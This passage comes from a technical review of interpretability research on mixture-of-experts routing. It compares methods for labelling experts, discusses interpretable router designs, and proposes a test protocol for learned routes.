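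Most research on explaining routes concerns native routers. Researchers can borrow its methods for learned routers, but they shouldn't assume that its findings apply.

### Labels for native experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, had a language model label every expert in 14 layers of three mixture-of-experts models. The language model based each label on the 20 passages where the expert added the largest vector to the residual stream, and on the words that vector promoted. A judge then used the label to classify ten passages where the expert was active and ten where other experts were. Most labels had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for answering "yes" every time.

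Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, instead of covering whole domains. They tested 30 experts from OLMoE on new prompts based on each expert's label. One prompt ended in "the elephant in the room", where the expert should respond to "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert being tested was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. On prompts written for other experts, the tested expert did not run in 80% of cases.

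These results are weaker than they look. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so any expert that runs and promotes the word is automatically among the top eight. An expert chosen at random would not run 87.5% of the time. The test also measures each expert's contribution without changing the model, so it doesn't show what would happen if the expert were removed.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, use SAE features to explain why an expert runs. If h_i is the router's score for expert i, and the model runs k experts, let τ_i be the kth-highest score among the other experts. The routing margin is

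$$m_i(x) = h_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$$

Expert i runs when its margin m_i is positive. A feature with strength z_f and direction d_f contributes about z_f d_f · ∇m_i to the margin. Lasy and colleagues select up to 45 features for each expert, favouring those that contribute mostly when the expert runs. For each feature, a language model takes passages where the feature is active and compares those that trigger the expert with those that do not. It then writes one description of when the expert runs.

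A judge applied the description to 15 passages that used the expert and 85 that did not. The table gives the average F1 scores, including those for Herbst and colleagues' method on the same test.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Description from SAE features | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Description from the expert's largest outputs | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |

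Answering "yes" every time would score only 0.26 here, so these scores aren't comparable with the 0.8 above. RouterInterp's descriptions are clearly better than the alternatives but still unreliable. On gpt-oss-20b, more than half of the passages the judge matched to an expert were not routed to it.

The SAE features contain more information about routes than the descriptions convey. Linear classifiers using all the active features predicted which experts ran, with F1 scores of 0.73 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 in one layer of OLMoE. Predictions from token frequencies scored 0.30 and 0.56. These scores are for individual tokens, so the gap between the classifiers and the descriptions only roughly indicates how much information the descriptions omit.

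### One task or many

Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert specializes in many unrelated, fine-grained features, which they call superposed specialization. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering. Load balancing may also contribute, because it can spread text from one domain over many experts.

One way to test whether each expert has a single topic is to sort feature descriptions into clusters by meaning and count how many clusters each expert's 20 most predictive features occupy. With about 50 clusters, an expert with a single topic would occupy one, and random assignment would give about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. One expert's description included both C preprocessor directives and spices and herbs.

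This is good evidence against the idea that each expert covers one narrow topic, but weaker evidence against the idea that each covers a broad domain. The features of a medical expert could fall into separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and drugs. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert, so it leaves out whatever experts have in common.

The two studies partly disagree because they sample experts differently. Herbst and colleagues label an expert from the passages where its output is largest, which may reveal its main task but miss its others. In Lasy and colleagues' test, 19% of the OLMoE labels produced this way were so narrow that they scored zero.

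Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, tested whether native routes depend on meaning as well as spelling. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, either in the same sense or in different senses, and asked the model to define it. They scored the overlap between the two sets of experts as

$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected by chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected by chance}}$$

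DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of 256 routed experts, so two random selections share 0.25 experts on average. If two sentences shared four experts, the score would be 3.75/7.75, or 0.48. Overlap was lower for different senses of a word in DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, and the gap was largest in DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 also has far more experts than Mixtral, so its larger gap may not come from model size alone.

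### How routers and experts align in training

Native routes can be informative about experts because the two learn from the same tokens. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show this from the gradients. When token x goes to expert i, the gradients of the router vector r_i and of each row v of the expert's input matrices are both multiples of x:

$$\nabla_{r_i}\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,x, \qquad \nabla_{v}\mathcal{L} = \delta\,x$$

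Both therefore accumulate the tokens that the expert has processed, though with different weights. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, higher router scores were associated with stronger responses inside the selected expert.

Ahrac and colleagues also removed the router's direction from the inputs of the selected experts, one OLMoE layer at a time, while keeping the routes fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the prediction loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction did, so the experts use some of the same information as the router.

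The gradient argument doesn't apply directly to a Switch SAE. It requires that a router vector get no gradient from tokens sent to other experts, but a Switch SAE's softmax covers all experts, so every router vector gets some gradient from every activation.

A balancing loss has the same effect in a language model. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each, one with the loss and one without. The average cosine similarity between router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. They conclude that the loss makes the experts less distinct. But some of the similarity may be harmless, because a component shared by all router vectors doesn't affect routing. Comparing the differences between router vectors would be a better test.

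In another model, researchers replaced the learned router with a running average of each expert's past tokens and sent new tokens to the experts with the most similar averages. Perplexity rose by only 2.6%, from 15.01 to 15.40. These routes are easy to explain because a researcher can show the kinds of tokens that formed each average. The increase in loss was 2.7 times as large for tokens that were consistently close calls between experts as for tokens with the clearest routes. The experiment shows that simple averages can route almost as well as a learned router, but it doesn't show that learned routers work the same way.

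### Models designed for interpretable routing

MoE-X, from Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, has a router with an explicit rule. It sends each token to the experts that should need the fewest active neurons. To avoid running every expert, it estimates the share of active neurons in expert j as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_j}{s_j}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and m_j and s_j are the estimated mean and spread of the neurons' inputs. The experts use ReLU, which switches off every neuron with a negative input.

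Yang and colleagues trained small models on chess games and tested how well single neurons identified facts about the board. MoE-X scored 0.428 for coverage of these facts and 0.840 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.424 and 0.734 for a standard mixture of experts. Most of the gain in reconstruction came from ReLU, which alone raised the score to 0.829, while the new router alone raised it to 0.740. On ordinary text, the neurons of the small MoE-X were about as easy to describe as the features of an SAE on GPT-2. All of these scores measure neurons rather than routing decisions. The routing rule explains how the router chooses an expert, but not what the tokens sent to that expert have in common.

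*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts each expert to one coordinate of its layer's output. The language model has 768 experts per layer, and the router selects 38 for each token. If an expert isn't selected, its coordinate is zero. That zero is part of the model's own computation, whereas a zero for an unselected SAE expert reflects only the SAE's routing.

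A judge described each coordinate from 20 passages, then rated how well the description fitted 20 others. To correct for vague descriptions that fit almost anything, Mankash and colleagues also rated descriptions borrowed from other coordinates. If r is the rating of the correct description and q that of the borrowed one, specificity is

$$\frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

| Model | Correct description | Borrowed description | Specificity |
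|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| Without experts | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |

The standard mixture has the best uncorrected rating and the worst specificity. It also predicts text better than the wide design, with a loss of 2.22 compared with 2.417.

These descriptions cover only the output coordinates. A separate synthetic task tested the routes, using data with 32 known hidden causes. The selected experts carried 4.34 bits of information about the cause, out of a possible 5, compared with 4.29 in a standard mixture. The wide design made the outputs easier to interpret but the routes only slightly more informative.

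### A protocol for learned routes

The table shows which of the following tests appear in the studies described so far.

| Test | Learned SAE routers | MFA charts | Native routers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the route | only a check with past-tense verbs | yes, from the densest passages | yes |
| Predict the route from the label | no | no | yes |
| Measure flips under paraphrase | no | no | partly, with word senses |
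| Measure flips under small noise | no | no | no |
| Compare with random routes | no | no | yes, for dictionary fit |
| Intervene across a boundary | no | partly, by swapping and steering | no, only with routes held fixed |

As with charts, whoever labels a route should see a random sample of the passages its expert receives, taken from held-out documents. They should also see activations for which the expert ranked second, since these show where the boundary lies.

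The detection test for features can also measure how well a label predicts routes. If the expert receives a share q of the test passages, a judge that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 2q/(1 + q), so researchers should report q. A mixture with 32,000 charts needs a different format, because a typical chart receives only about one activation in 32,000. The judge can instead choose between the labels of the correct chart and its nine nearest neighbours, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Researchers should also compare the label with a table of common tokens. If the table predicts routes as well as the label does, the label may add nothing beyond vocabulary.

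A researcher can test what a routing decision means by paraphrasing each passage and comparing the routes of corresponding words. Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance. The agreement expected by chance is $\sum_i f_i^2$, where $f_i$ is the share of words routed to expert $i$. With 16 equally used experts, 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.68. Whether a changed route is a failure depends on the route's label. A route labelled "contract law" should stay the same after a paraphrase, but one labelled "words ending in -ing" may change. Pairs of passages that use the same word in different senses test whether the route changes when the meaning does.

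One test is to add small noise to an activation and see whether its route changes. Noise that is equally strong in all directions makes this a lenient test in high dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B, noise with 10% of an activation's length typically moves it by only 0.2% of its length along any given direction, including the one toward the boundary. Noise with the same covariance as the mixture model's reconstruction errors is more realistic. Each time the route changes, the researcher should reconstruct the original activation with both experts or charts. If both do equally well, the route was close to arbitrary, but if the original choice does much better, the boundary separates regions that need different descriptions.

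**Comparison with random routes.** Bistras and Johnson shuffled native expert identities to test reconstruction, but a similar control for labels needs random regions. For a Switch SAE, a researcher can freeze a router with random vectors and train the experts around it. For an MFA, they can pick random activations as centres and assign every other activation to the nearest one. These regions still group similar activations together, so some will get plausible labels by chance. The learned routes should be easier to predict from their labels than the random ones.

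Researchers can test what a routing decision means by intervening across the boundary between two regions. With a native router, they can keep the activation fixed and run the second-choice expert in place of the selected one, which isolates the effect of the route. A learned router's route isn't part of the language model, so they have to move the activation itself, for example part of the way towards a real activation in the neighbouring region. The control is a move of equal length towards another activation in the original region. If the original region is labelled "legal text" and the neighbouring one "medical text", only the move towards the neighbouring region should make medical words more likely.

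The predictions may change gradually as an activation moves from one region to the other, with no abrupt change at the boundary. Then the labels can still describe the two regions accurately, but the boundary between them only reflects how the atlas divides the space. Shafran and colleagues moved activations between charts in their swapping and steering experiments, but did not compare these moves with moves of equal length within a chart.
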